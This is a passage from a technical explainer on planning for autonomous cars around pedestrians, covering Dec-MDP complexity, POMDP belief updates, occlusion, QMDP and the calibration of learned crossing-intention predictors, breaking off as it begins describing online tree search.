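A large number of policies does not by itself make a problem hard. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an ordinary MDP also has exponentially many policies, |A| to the power of the number of states. Backward induction avoids listing them, but it cannot work state by state in a Dec-MDP, where a state has no value of its own. The car's best action at the last step depends on what the pedestrian will do, and that depends on what she has seen, which the car does not know.

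Some exact solvers restore a kind of backward induction by planning over the probabilities of all pairs of observation sequences. In the example above, there are 64 pairs by the fourth step, 4,096 by the seventh and 67 million by the fourteenth. According to *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), this growth remains even if every action has only one possible result, because uncertainty about the starting state alone can produce many different sequences.

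### What the complexity results prove

Bernstein and colleagues showed that no method can avoid this growth in every case. Their results concern a yes-or-no version of the planning problem, which asks whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward. Complexity theorists classify such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

The question is P-complete for an ordinary MDP, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. It is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For a Dec-MDP or a Dec-POMDP, it is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a machine could guess an answer and check it in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP are different, so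 no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem. Most also believe that some problems in NEXP can't be solved in exponential time, in which case the general problem takes longer than that in the worst case.

The two-agent Dec-MDP, which is the case that matters for a car and a pedestrian, was the last for which the result was proved. In an earlier version of the paper from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved it for Dec-POMDPs with two agents, but for Dec-MDPs only with three or more. They proved the Dec-MDP result by adding a third agent that sees everything and can do nothing, which makes the state jointly observable without changing the problem. Because this method needs a third agent, it doesn't cover Dec-MDPs with only two.

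Both proofs use a puzzle that asks whether a square board can be tiled with a given set of tile types, following rules about which types may touch. The board can be enormous because the puzzle specifies only the length of its side. In the planning version, a process picks two squares at random and tells each agent about one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square without knowing the other agent's square, and they receive a penalty if their answers break a rule. Since any two squares might come up, the agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both answer from the same legal tiling of the whole board. A method for finding good joint policies could therefore also solve the puzzle. The 2002 proof adds a stage in which the agents repeat their locations bit by bit, so that the process can check their answers without storing the locations in the state. This keeps the state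 jointly observable.

A car and a pedestrian face a milder form of the same difficulty. Each has seen something different, and their actions have to be compatible for every combination of what they might have seen.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. A street model easily meets that condition, since it has about a dozen steps and a grid like Thornton's gives it about 2,500 states. But NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular crossing may still be quick to solve. A two- or three-step model with few observations is small enough to solve by listing every joint policy.

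Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best joint policy is as hard as NEXP. They also show that, for the classes they study, communication between agents can improve the outcome but does not reduce the worst-case complexity. The number of possible policies still grows rapidly when the agents do not share a reward. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) counts policies that also depend on the agent's own past actions, and finds 2⁸⁵ per player at four steps in one benchmark with two actions.

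In practice, researchers often limit how much each agent remembers. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) replaces the full history with a few memory states, and the method runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and memory states. It was tested on Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents must work out from unreliable sounds which of two doors hides a tiger. Over 100 steps, the total reward was −123 with one memory state (equivalent to no memory), 120 with two and 152 with four. In a test where agents push boxes together, more memory raised the reward over 20 steps only from 448 to 474. Memory could matter a lot or very little at a street crossing, depending on whether a single glance tells the car and the pedestrian enough.

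The computation needed to solve a general Dec-POMDP also rises exponentially with the number of agents, so adding pedestrians makes the problem harder still. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, limit this growth by counting how many agents follow each policy instead of tracking every agent separately. Their method requires the agents to be interchangeable in the model. That assumption might be reasonable for a dozen children leaving a school, but the car is never interchangeable with them.

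### An easier class, and where it fits a street

Becker and colleagues found an exact method for Dec-MDPs in which the agents barely interact. Each agent has its own part of the state, and these conditions must hold:

- The next local state depends only on the agent's present local state, its own action and outside factors such as the time of day (transition independence).
- What an agent observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own action (observation independence).
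- Each agent sees its own part of the state fully.

The reward may still depend on what both agents do. For example, when Mars rovers explore neighbouring areas without radio contact, a second photograph of the same rock adds less reward than the first.

Under these conditions an agent learns nothing about the others while acting, so it can ignore its past observations and base each action on its current local state. If each agent has two possible local states at every step after the first, a four-step policy must cover 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 cases instead of 15. That leaves 2,187 local policies instead of 14 million. The problem is then NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case but far easier than NEXP. If the reward also splits into a separate part for each agent, the problem breaks up into ordinary MDPs. Goldman and Zilberstein also give exact polynomial-time solutions for some cases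 where the agents pursue a goal.

A street meets the first condition reasonably well. Until they collide, the car's speed depends on its own brakes and the pedestrian's position on her own legs. The collision penalty fits the reward structure too. It adds

−1000 × P(car reaches the crossing line at step k) × P(pedestrian reaches it at step k)

for each step k. The method of Becker and colleagues uses the fact that the pedestrian's policy matters to the car only through her probabilities in this formula. It adds the expected penalty to the car's own rewards, finds every car policy that is best for some set of her probabilities, works out her best reply to each one and keeps the best pair.

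Observation independence is the condition that fails. Becker and colleagues require that no agent can do anything another agent could detect, so a rover could not even leave a mark on a rock for another rover. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) states the requirement in terms of observations alone, so an agent's next observation may depend only on its last observation and its own action. A car that can see a pedestrian violates this requirement as soon as she moves. The easier class therefore describes agents that can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot observe each other while carrying it out.

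The class nearly fits on one stretch of road, where the van hides the car and the pedestrian from each other. Neither can detect what the other does there, so each has to act on what it assumed beforehand. The class stops applying when they come into each other's view, which is also when the pedestrian can start to react to the car.

### How well a real pedestrian fits

A planner can install a policy in a car but not in a pedestrian. *Probabilistic Decision-Making Models for Multi-Agent Systems and Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, 2023), a robotics thesis, uses this distinction to separate its two halves. For teams of robots, the thesis solves Dec-POMDPs and installs the resulting policies in every robot. When a robot works with a person, only the robot can be controlled, so the thesis solves a POMDP whose state includes the person's internal state.

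You's method still uses the joint model to guess how people might behave, by supposing that the person plans as if she could control the robot as well. The robot then looks for a policy that works across many of the resulting behaviours. The method was tested with simulated and real people in a simulated environment. The tasks did not involve traffic, but the same approach could give a car a range of plausible pedestrian behaviours, each based on a plan for both the pedestrian and the car.

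If the car instead assumes that the pedestrian will follow her part of a single joint plan, the computed reward can be badly wrong. In the one-step example, keep/wait has a computed reward of −1, but if one pedestrian in a hundred goes anyway, the car's average reward is −10.99.

A shared reward is just as doubtful, even when nobody wants a collision. In the example, both good plans have a total cost of 1, which falls on whoever waits. Adding the two parties' costs together makes the plans tie, although the passenger prefers one and the pedestrian the other. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (COINE 2026 workshop), give the two sides separate payoffs for this reason. When the car tries to protect people outside it, they find the same two stable outcomes, in which one side goes and the other stops. When the car always stops,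 they find that the pedestrian does best by always going, so she can exploit the car's caution.

Their model is a game, not a Dec-MDP. The car and the pedestrian each choose once, at the same moment, and the car does not observe, update or plan ahead. But the model does identify that a pedestrian may take advantage of the car, which a shared reward rules out because a pedestrian with the same reward as the car has no reason to do so.

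The model must also correctly describe what the pedestrian sees. The observation function O can represent a distracted pedestrian by including noise and oversights, but the engineers have to know how distracted she is. Suppose they assume that she misjudges the car's movement once in 10,000 times, when on this street it is once in 20. In the version of the example where the car moves first, they would expect a reward of −1.1 for keeping speed but get about −51. The true figure for yielding is −1.1, so the mistake hardly affects that plan. If the state includes whether she is paying attention, which she may not know herself, joint observability also fails and the model is a Dec-POMDP.

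*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) simulates a pedestrian who gets limited, noisy information about nearby vehicles, which an observation function might have to represent. She estimates how the vehicles are moving, then stops, walks, runs or steps back. She repeats this as the traffic changes, so she may start to cross and then retreat. A local policy can represent such reversals because it depends on everything she has observed. But an optimal policy would use those observations perfectly, while the simulated pedestrian has limits on perception and thought that a Dec-MDP solver normally leaves out.

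### What planners do instead

Very few published planners appear to solve an explicit Dec-MDP for a car and a pedestrian. The clearest uses of the model in traffic involve only vehicles, which, unlike pedestrians, can run the policies engineers give them.

*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes its problem as a Dec-MDP in which every vehicle chooses an action without knowing what the others have decided. Its method searches for good joint actions by sampling possible futures. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) uses a closely related model in which an action can last for several steps. Both formulations list agents, states, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Neither includes observations,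 so both drop the assumption that each agent has its own partial view. By the definition of Bernstein and colleagues, they are closer to joint MDPs in which all agents choose at once than to Dec-MDPs.

Lifshits, Bilik and Katz (2026) include local observations in *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* and call their problem a Dec-POMDP. Each vehicle knows its own position and speed but does not see the others. A central "master" program observes all of them and broadcasts four numbers that summarise a plan for the whole junction. Once a second, each vehicle uses these numbers and its own position and speed to raise or lower its target speed by 5 m/s. The master program and the vehicles both learn by trial and error. A vehicle gains 50 points for getting across, and loses 300 for a collision and 5 for every step.

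They tested the system in simulation on 72 versions of a junction with five vehicles, of which it controlled three. The other two drove straight through at a constant 20 m/s. There were no collisions in the evaluation, and the average crossing took 7.8 steps, 38% fewer than with the best alternative they tried. A system trained on three vehicles succeeded in 94% of runs with five. The master received the reward of the worst-off vehicle, and when they replaced this with the average reward, success fell to 80%.

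The master makes the system less decentralised because it supplies much of the information that a vehicle cannot observe. A pedestrian has no receiver for those four numbers. The two uncontrolled vehicles in the experiment are the closest equivalent to a pedestrian because they ignore the plan, but they never change speed, so they are much easier to predict than a person.

Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert (2021) come closer to modelling the car and the pedestrian as two decision-makers. They simulate one car and one pedestrian at an unmarked crosswalk, and in the advanced version both learn how to behave by trial and error. Neither is given its half of a jointly optimal plan, so the model drops the assumption of a common planning stage. Game-theoretic models such as *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) drop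 the shared reward and allow for pedestrians who reason imperfectly.

Most other planners treat the car as the only decision-maker. The simplest way to do this is to model the pedestrian as a random process. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on safe autonomous systems, models the car as an MDP and the pedestrian as a Markov chain, which moves between states by chance and has no actions. It uses the product of the two models as a shield, a check that intervenes when the car's chosen action is too risky. Each pedestrian has a separate shield. The construction assumes that the car and the pedestrian behave independently, so it leaves out the pedestrian's decisions and reactions to the car. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the shield cannot represent someone who steps out because the car has slowed.

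*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) first samples a decision for the pedestrian, such as go or wait, from probabilities that depend on the traffic around her, and then samples a movement that fits the decision. She reacts to the car, but she does not optimise anything and has no policy for the planner to choose.

*PORCA* (2018), a planner for driving through crowds, uses a similar idea inside the car's POMDP. Its modelled pedestrians have intentions that the car cannot observe, and they adjust their paths to avoid the car and one another. When a pedestrian is close to the car, the model gives her more responsibility for avoiding a collision because, unlike the car, she can sidestep. The planner therefore assumes some cooperation from her, as a Dec-MDP would, but does not compute a plan for her. This assumption is probably realistic for people who are watching the car, but less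 so for someone looking at a phone.

Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues use a POMDP for the situation in the one-step example, where a vehicle and a pedestrian reach a crossing without signals and it is unclear who should go first. Intent is a hidden variable in their model, and the car moves to communicate as well as to get across. Giving up the joint plan also simplifies the car's problem, because the car no longer has to find a policy for the pedestrian. In the one-step example, it needs only an up-to-date estimate of q.

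## Estimating what a pedestrian intends and what the car cannot see

The car has to revise q whenever the pedestrian moves, and whenever it can see behind the van and finds nobody there. A POMDP builds this revision into the plan, because the car chooses its actions based on its current belief.

### Updating a belief

A POMDP has all the parts of an MDP plus a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which is the chance of observing o once action a has led to state s′. The belief b gives every state s a probability b(s). After each action and observation, the car computes a new belief:

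b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts how the street has changed since the last step. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.1 that a pedestrian on the pavement means to cross. In the next half-second she takes a step towards the kerb. People who mean to cross do this with probability 0.6, and people who don't do it with probability 0.1. If her intention stays the same, the sum leaves the 0.1 unchanged, and the new probability is

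(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4

The step is six times as likely from someone who means to cross as from someone who doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 0.4. A second step would raise the probability to 0.8 and a third to 0.96. If she had stood still instead of taking the first step, the probability would have fallen to 0.047.

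In the example at 46 metres, holding 50 km/h was worthwhile only if the chance of the pedestrian stepping out was below about 1 in 10,000. If the car's initial estimate is 1 in 10, she would have to stand still for nine half-second observations in a row to bring it that low. Even nine is too few, because the calculation treats each observation as independent evidence. Someone who stands still for 4.5 seconds may well be waiting for the car to pass before she crosses.

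*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that the car can discard its old observations once it has updated the belief, because a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. A Dec-MDP policy generally cannot rely on such a belief alone, because it also has to allow for what the pedestrian has seen.

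Kaelbling and colleagues also consider a simpler design that acts only on the most probable state. This can work, but it ignores how uncertain the estimate is. If the probability that the pedestrian will step off the pavement is 0.4, the most probable state is that she will stay on it, and a car using this design would keep its speed.

### When only the intention is hidden

Planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation. Suppose a small model has 150 combinations of car position and speed, 100 pedestrian positions and 4 places the pedestrian might be heading for. That makes 60,000 states, and a general belief needs 59,999 separate probabilities (the last follows from the rest). But the car can measure its own position and speed and the pedestrian's position, so only her destination is hidden, and a belief about that needs just three probabilities.

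Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues (2013), in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, use this fact in a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP that keeps the visible and hidden parts of the state separate. When only the intention θ is hidden, the update shrinks to

b′(θ) ∝ P(y′ | x, y, θ) · b(θ)

where x is the car's state, y is where the pedestrian was and y′ is where she is now. (The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.) Her movement is the evidence, as in the worked update.

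The saving comes from how solvers store a policy. At 46 metres, holding speed had an expected cost of 10,000p and easing off had 1 + 5p. Each is a straight line in p, and the planner picks the lower line at the current belief. A solver for larger problems stores many such functions, called alpha vectors, each listing the value of one plan in every state. In the small model, an ordinary alpha vector has 60,000 entries. A mixed-observability one has four, although the solver needs a separate set for each of the 15,000 visible situations. This saving shrinks as more of the state becomes hidden. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a solver called SARSOP, which saves more work by considering only beliefs that the car could reach from its starting belief. SARSOP plans before the drive, whereas tree-search solvers plan during it.

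The model needs a rule for how a pedestrian moves under each intention. The simulations use a simplified version of an established crowd model, in which her goal attracts her and the car repels her. She responds to the car, but engineers fix her policy in advance and she does not share in the reward. Unlike a Dec-MDP, the model has no second decision-maker and no common objective.

The simulated car moved on a grid of 1 m squares at 0, 1 or 2 m/s, choosing once a second whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compared their planner with one that made the same belief updates but acted as if the pedestrian's most likely goal were certain. They adjusted the rewards so that both planners took about the same time, and ran each case 4,500 times. They counted an accident when the car and the pedestrian came within a set distance of each other. Noise affected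 the car's motion at the zebra crossing and the pedestrian's motion in the other three settings. These are the results with no noise and with the most noise.

| Setting | Noise | Accidents, most likely goal | Accidents, full belief | Average time, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 4.8% | 0% | 14.8 s, 14.7 s |
| Zebra crossing | High | 2.8% | 2.1% | 17.0 s, 16.8 s |
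| Road without a crossing | None | 2.5% | 0.3% | 7.6 s, 7.7 s |
| Road without a crossing | High | 5.8% | 5.0% | 10.1 s, 10.7 s |
| Open space | None | 0.8% | 0.02% | 11.3 s, 11.4 s |
| Open space | High | 3.0% | 2.7% | 14.6 s, 14.5 s |
| Narrow lane | None | 1.6% | 0.07% | 11.3 s, 11.5 s |
| Narrow lane | High | 4.0% | 3.2% | 18.4 s, 21.9 s |

Using the full belief helped a lot when people walked predictably but little when they didn't. On the road without a crossing, at medium noise, the rates were 6.1% and 5.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 4,500 runs. In the narrow lane at high noise, the safer planner was also noticeably slower.

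One run at the zebra crossing shows why the full-belief planner did better. The paths to the pedestrian's two possible goals overlapped at first, so after five seconds the belief was still split almost evenly between them. The planner that planned for only the most likely goal kept its speed, and when the pedestrian turned to cross a second later, it could neither stop nor get past in time. The full-belief planner had sped up at five seconds and was clear before the paths could meet. Anticipating a pedestrian can therefore mean speeding up, although at 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) misjudging whether the car can get past is far less dangerous than on the street with the van.

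The golf-cart test was a demonstration in a car park with three pedestrians. A laser scanner and a webcam located them, and the planner sent a speed instruction to the cart's controller twice a second. The cart ran a separate copy of the model for each person and followed the most cautious of the three. Two seconds in, the beliefs suggested that nobody would cross, but the cart stayed slow because the remaining chance of someone crossing, multiplied by the accident penalty, was still too high. It later waited for the middle pedestrian to cross and then drove on. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a single run and give no accident rate for the cart. A companion paper, *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance* (Bandyopadhyay, Chong and colleagues, 2013), reports a test of the method on a vehicle at a campus crossing in Singapore with several pedestrians, some of them jaywalking.

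In the model, a pedestrian's intention never changes. Adding a chance of switching at each step would fix this in principle, but someone has to estimate that chance.

### Representing someone who may not be there

There may not even be a pedestrian behind the van. A planner can handle this uncertainty with one more hidden variable, which is 1 if someone is there and 0 if not. Seeing nobody is then evidence that nobody is there, but only for the parts of the area that the car can see.

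Suppose there is a 5% chance that one person is standing behind the van, equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden area. Once the car has seen half of the area and found it empty, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

If one in a hundred people standing there would step out in front of the car, p starts at 1 in 2,000. It drops below 1 in 10,000 once the car has seen about four-fifths of the area. Until then the car in the 46-metre example should be slowing down.

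If the car has seen nothing new, its belief about hidden pedestrians should hardly change, but an approximate filter can get this wrong. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) represent the belief by a sample of imagined pedestrians, or particles, that keep walking. When a particle walks into view and the sensors detect nobody there, the filter reduces its weight. In one simulation, the belief that someone was there fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian who then appeared. Chen and colleagues fixed this by returning each such particle to its starting point for as long as that point remains hidden. The fix is deliberately cautious, because it discounts the weak evidence that a hidden area is empty when nobody emerges from it.

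They also varied the belief that the car started with, in 600 simulated runs for each value.

| Initial belief that someone is there | Runs with a collision | Average time, runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The starting belief mattered most when the pedestrian rushed out at the last moment. In those runs, the collision rate fell from 100% with a belief of 0 to 0% with a belief of 0.8. For a hesitant pedestrian, a belief of 0.2 was enough to cut the rate from 39.2% to 3.3%.

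However, every run included a pedestrian, so even a starting belief of 0.8 was an underestimate. On a real street most vans hide nobody, and a car that assumed 0.8 at each of them would lose time for little benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an AI model that interprets images could set the starting belief from the scene, for instance by choosing a high value when a bus is stopped at a crossing.

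Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, spread the belief evenly over all the hidden positions. A separate setting gives the probability that a pedestrian appears. Raising it made the car drive more slowly and need emergency braking less often. They chose its value, along with the rewards, by searching for the combination that gave the highest average speed without collisions in their test scenarios. The setting therefore controls how cautious the car is and is not an estimate of how often people emerge from behind parked cars. Because the pedestrian's position, speed and direction can all be hidden, their model has about 1.5 million states and gains little from mixed observability. They solve it with an approximation called QMDP.

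### QMDP and the value of a better view

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced QMDP in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It first solves the problem as an ordinary MDP, as if the car could see everything. This gives each action a cost in each state:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

On the road, the car averages these costs over its belief and takes the action with the lowest average, Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a). The calculation is fast because it needs only one alpha vector per action.

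The flaw in QMDP is the term minₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which picks the best next action separately for each state. The car could do that only if it knew the state by then. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* describes QMDP as equivalent to assuming full observability after the first step. Under that assumption, every action reveals the full state, so QMDP assigns no extra value to actions that would actually reveal more.

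For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone behind the van is about to cross. The car can stay in its lane, where its view will still be blocked after the next step, or take a penalty of 0.2 units to move half a metre outwards and see behind the van. It then chooses between holding 50 km/h and slowing to 30, with the same penalties as at 46 metres. The penalty for slowing is 1 unit if nobody steps out and 6 if someone does.

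If the car stays in its lane, it has to slow down without knowing whether a pedestrian is there, and the expected penalty is 1 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.05. If it moves out, it slows down only when it sees someone, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.2 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.26.

| Action now | Actual expected cost | Cost according to QMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Move outwards | 0.26 | 0.26 |

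QMDP assigns both actions a cost of 0.06, the cost for a fully informed car, and adds 0.2 for moving, so the car stays in its lane. A step later, the information QMDP assumed it would have has not arrived, and the car slows down at four times the cost of the better plan. QMDP could still move outwards for another reason, such as to leave more room, but never to get a better view. The branching planner of Phiquepal and Toussaint has the same limitation.

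Thornton uses QMDP for the crosswalk behind a large stationary vehicle. The eleven actions set the speed from 0% to 100% of the desired value in steps of ten. The observations are the number of map squares that the laser sensor cannot see, grouped into ten ranges, and whether a separate program has detected a pedestrian. Reaching the end of the path earns 100 points. Moving while someone is crossing loses 50, and exceeding 6 m/s when the car sees nobody crossing loses 5.

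When the pedestrian was hidden, the POMDP car got stuck behind the vehicle. A simpler controller, which reduced speed in proportion to the number of unseen squares, sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was in plain view, both controllers stopped the car at the crosswalk, though the POMDP car barely got round the vehicle and its speed was erratic. Each method was simulated only once in each scene, so the results illustrate how the methods behave but give little evidence of how often either would fail.

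The observation model probably explains part of the excessive caution. When nobody is crossing, every observation is equally likely, so the detector reports a pedestrian half the time. When someone is crossing, the model favours a detection by 30%. If this means 65% instead of 50%, a detection raises a 50% belief that someone is crossing to only 57%, and seeing nobody lowers it to only 41%. Thornton starts the belief at 50%, where moving at all has an expected penalty of 25 points. Because the evidence is so weak, the belief takes a long time to fall when nobody is crossing. Thornton says the observation model is the part that most needs improvement.

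Thornton considers QMDP a good fit because the car's actions do not gather information. This holds in the model, where the chance of each observation depends only on whether someone is crossing, but on a road, moving forward or outwards changes what the sensors can see. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a related POMDP controller ran in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two versions and tests both on a vehicle.

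A full POMDP solution needs no separate reward for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gain knowledge, since most do both. A better view has value because it leads to better decisions later. Chen and colleagues instead add an explicit bonus for actions that could settle whether a pedestrian is visible. Their planner needs the bonus because it compares fixed sequences of accelerations, which contain no later decisions for the information to improve. Engineers must also judge how large to make the bonus.

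### Learned predictors as a source of evidence

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for a step towards the kerb were invented. A real car could get such numbers from a neural network trained on video of pedestrians. The network can also use gaze, posture, traffic lights and the layout of the road. In *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, for example, Orvati Nia and Lin (2025) improved accuracy by 4.75% over a baseline by adding the state of the traffic lights and the pedestrian's apparent size.

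The network's output cannot replace the planner's belief directly, because it reflects the share of people who crossed in the training data, which may be quite different from the share on a particular street. Suppose half the people in the training data crossed and the network gives someone a 0.8 probability of crossing. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so the evidence multiplies them by four. On a street where one person in ten crosses, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The planner also should not apply this factor again for every video frame, because overlapping clips contain much the same evidence.

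Another method treats the network's prediction as the observation and measures how often it is right for each kind of pedestrian. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for two versions of PSI, a collection of driving videos. On PSI 1.0, the network flagged 84% of the people labelled as crossing and 5.7% of the others, so a "crossing" prediction multiplies the odds of crossing by about 15. On the larger and more varied PSI 2.0, it flagged 81% and 39%, so the odds only about double, which is weaker evidence than the single step towards the kerb in the worked update.

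| Dataset | Belief before | After a "crossing" verdict | After a "not crossing" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI 1.0 | 10% | 62% | 1.9% |
| PSI 2.0 | 10% | 19% | 3.3% |

Neither "not crossing" output brings the belief anywhere near 1 in 10,000, so the car in the 46-metre example would slow down whatever the network's output. The output could still help with decisions that have a higher threshold, such as whether to stop and wait.

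*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) reports results on two other video collections, JAAD and PIE. The network uses half a second of video to predict whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Crossing pedestrians it identified | "Crossing" verdicts that were right |
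|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | JAAD, behaviour subset | 74% | 86% | 76% |
| Li and colleagues | JAAD, all pedestrians | 93% | 99% | 73% |
| Li and colleagues | PIE | 90% | 81% | 83% |
| Ashayer and colleagues | PSI 1.0 | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Ashayer and colleagues | PSI 2.0 | 73% | 81% | 76% |

Accuracy depends heavily on which pedestrians are in the dataset. The full JAAD set consists of the behaviour subset plus 2,100 people who did not cross. Accuracy is 74% on the subset and 93% on the full set, even though about a quarter of the "crossing" predictions are wrong in both.

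Both networks also receive information that a car would have to work out for itself. Li and colleagues use the datasets' labels for gaze, gestures and road layout. Ashayer and colleagues include features drawn from written explanations by human annotators. Their network's accuracy on PSI 1.0 fell from 88% to 73% when they removed the group of inputs that includes these text features, traffic speed and traffic density.

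Removing the recording car's speed from the inputs lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' network on PIE from 90% to 83%. But a human was driving that car and may have slowed down after judging that the pedestrian would cross, so the network may be relying partly on the driver's prediction. An autonomous car has no such driver, and its speed would be set by the planner that uses the network's prediction.

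The warning time is also short. In the example at 46 metres, the pedestrian steps out when the car is 15 m away. One second earlier, a car at 50 km/h is 29 m from the crossing line and would have to brake at 4.4 m/s² to reach 30 km/h by the 15 m point. Two seconds earlier, it is 43 m from the line and would have to brake at 2.2 m/s².

### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A planner needs calibrated probabilities because it multiplies the probability that a pedestrian will cross by the penalty for a collision. Calibrated means that about 20% of the pedestrians given a 20% chance of crossing do cross. Accuracy doesn't measure this, since it only counts how often the network's prediction is right.

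Suppose 1,000 pedestrians look much alike and ten of them step out. One network gives each pedestrian a 1% probability of stepping out, and another gives each 0.001%. Both predict that nobody will step out, so both are 99% accurate. With the costs from the 46-metre example, the first network makes the car ease off every time, at a total cost of 1,000 + 10 × 5 = 1,050 units. The second makes it hold its speed every time and hit ten people, at a total cost of 100,000 units.

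Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups and averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates. For the probability of crossing, Ashayer and colleagues report an error of 0.36 on PSI 1.0 and 0.31 on PSI 2.0. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on separate data, reduced the error on PSI 2.0 to 0.19 but did not reduce the error on PSI 1.0.

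The PSI 1.0 figure is hard to accept because Ashayer and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.093 for the same predictions, and the average gap cannot exceed the square root of that, about 0.30. They may have calculated the calibration error in a non-standard way, which would put the PSI 2.0 figures in doubt as well.

They get much smaller errors, 0.05 and 0.04, by checking only the network's confidence in its predicted answer. This is less useful to a planner because opposite mistakes can cancel. Suppose 20% of the people given a 10% chance of crossing do cross, and everyone given a 90% chance crosses. If the groups are equal in size, the network is 90% confident and right 90% of the time overall, but both crossing probabilities are wrong by ten percentage points.

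Li and colleagues compare their network with nineteen others on accuracy and related scores, but not on calibration. Similarly, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) finds that calibration under incomplete observations has not been studied enough in predicting when cars will change lanes.

Even a good average would not be enough, because the decision to hold speed depends on very small probabilities. PIE has 1,842 pedestrians. If a network had rated every one of them as almost certain not to cross, and none had crossed, the data would show with 95% confidence only that the true crossing rate was below about 1 in 600. Confirming a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 such pedestrians without a single crossing.

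## Computing a plan in real time

A car has only a fraction of a second to choose an action, even with perfectly calibrated probabilities. At 50 km/h, it covers a third of its stopping distance in half a second. Solving a realistic POMDP exactly takes far longer than that, so planners on moving vehicles search a small sample of possible futures. The choice of sample affects how well they handle rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

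### Why exact solutions take too long

Because SARSOP plans before the drive, its policy has to cover every situation the car might meet, and it cannot account for anything on the street that is missing from the model. An online planner instead searches for the best action only for the current belief.

Even this smaller problem is too large to solve exactly. The possible futures form a tree that splits at every step, first by the car's action and then by what it observes. With |A| actions, |Z| observations and H steps, the tree has (|A| × |Z|)ᴴ end points. Three actions and ten observations give about 22 billion end points after seven steps. The planning problem in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) had about 10³¹ possible observations at every step, because each one combined the vehicle's position and speed with the positions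 of six pedestrians.

Backward induction was manageable when the car could see the whole state, because many routes lead to the same state. But when it can't, different histories usually produce different beliefs, so the branches of this tree rarely rejoin.

### Searching a sample of possible futures

Online tree search estimates the value of each action by simulation:

1. The planner draws a possible state of the street from the belief. If a pedestrian has a 0.4 probability of crossing, she crosses in about 40 of every 100 draws.
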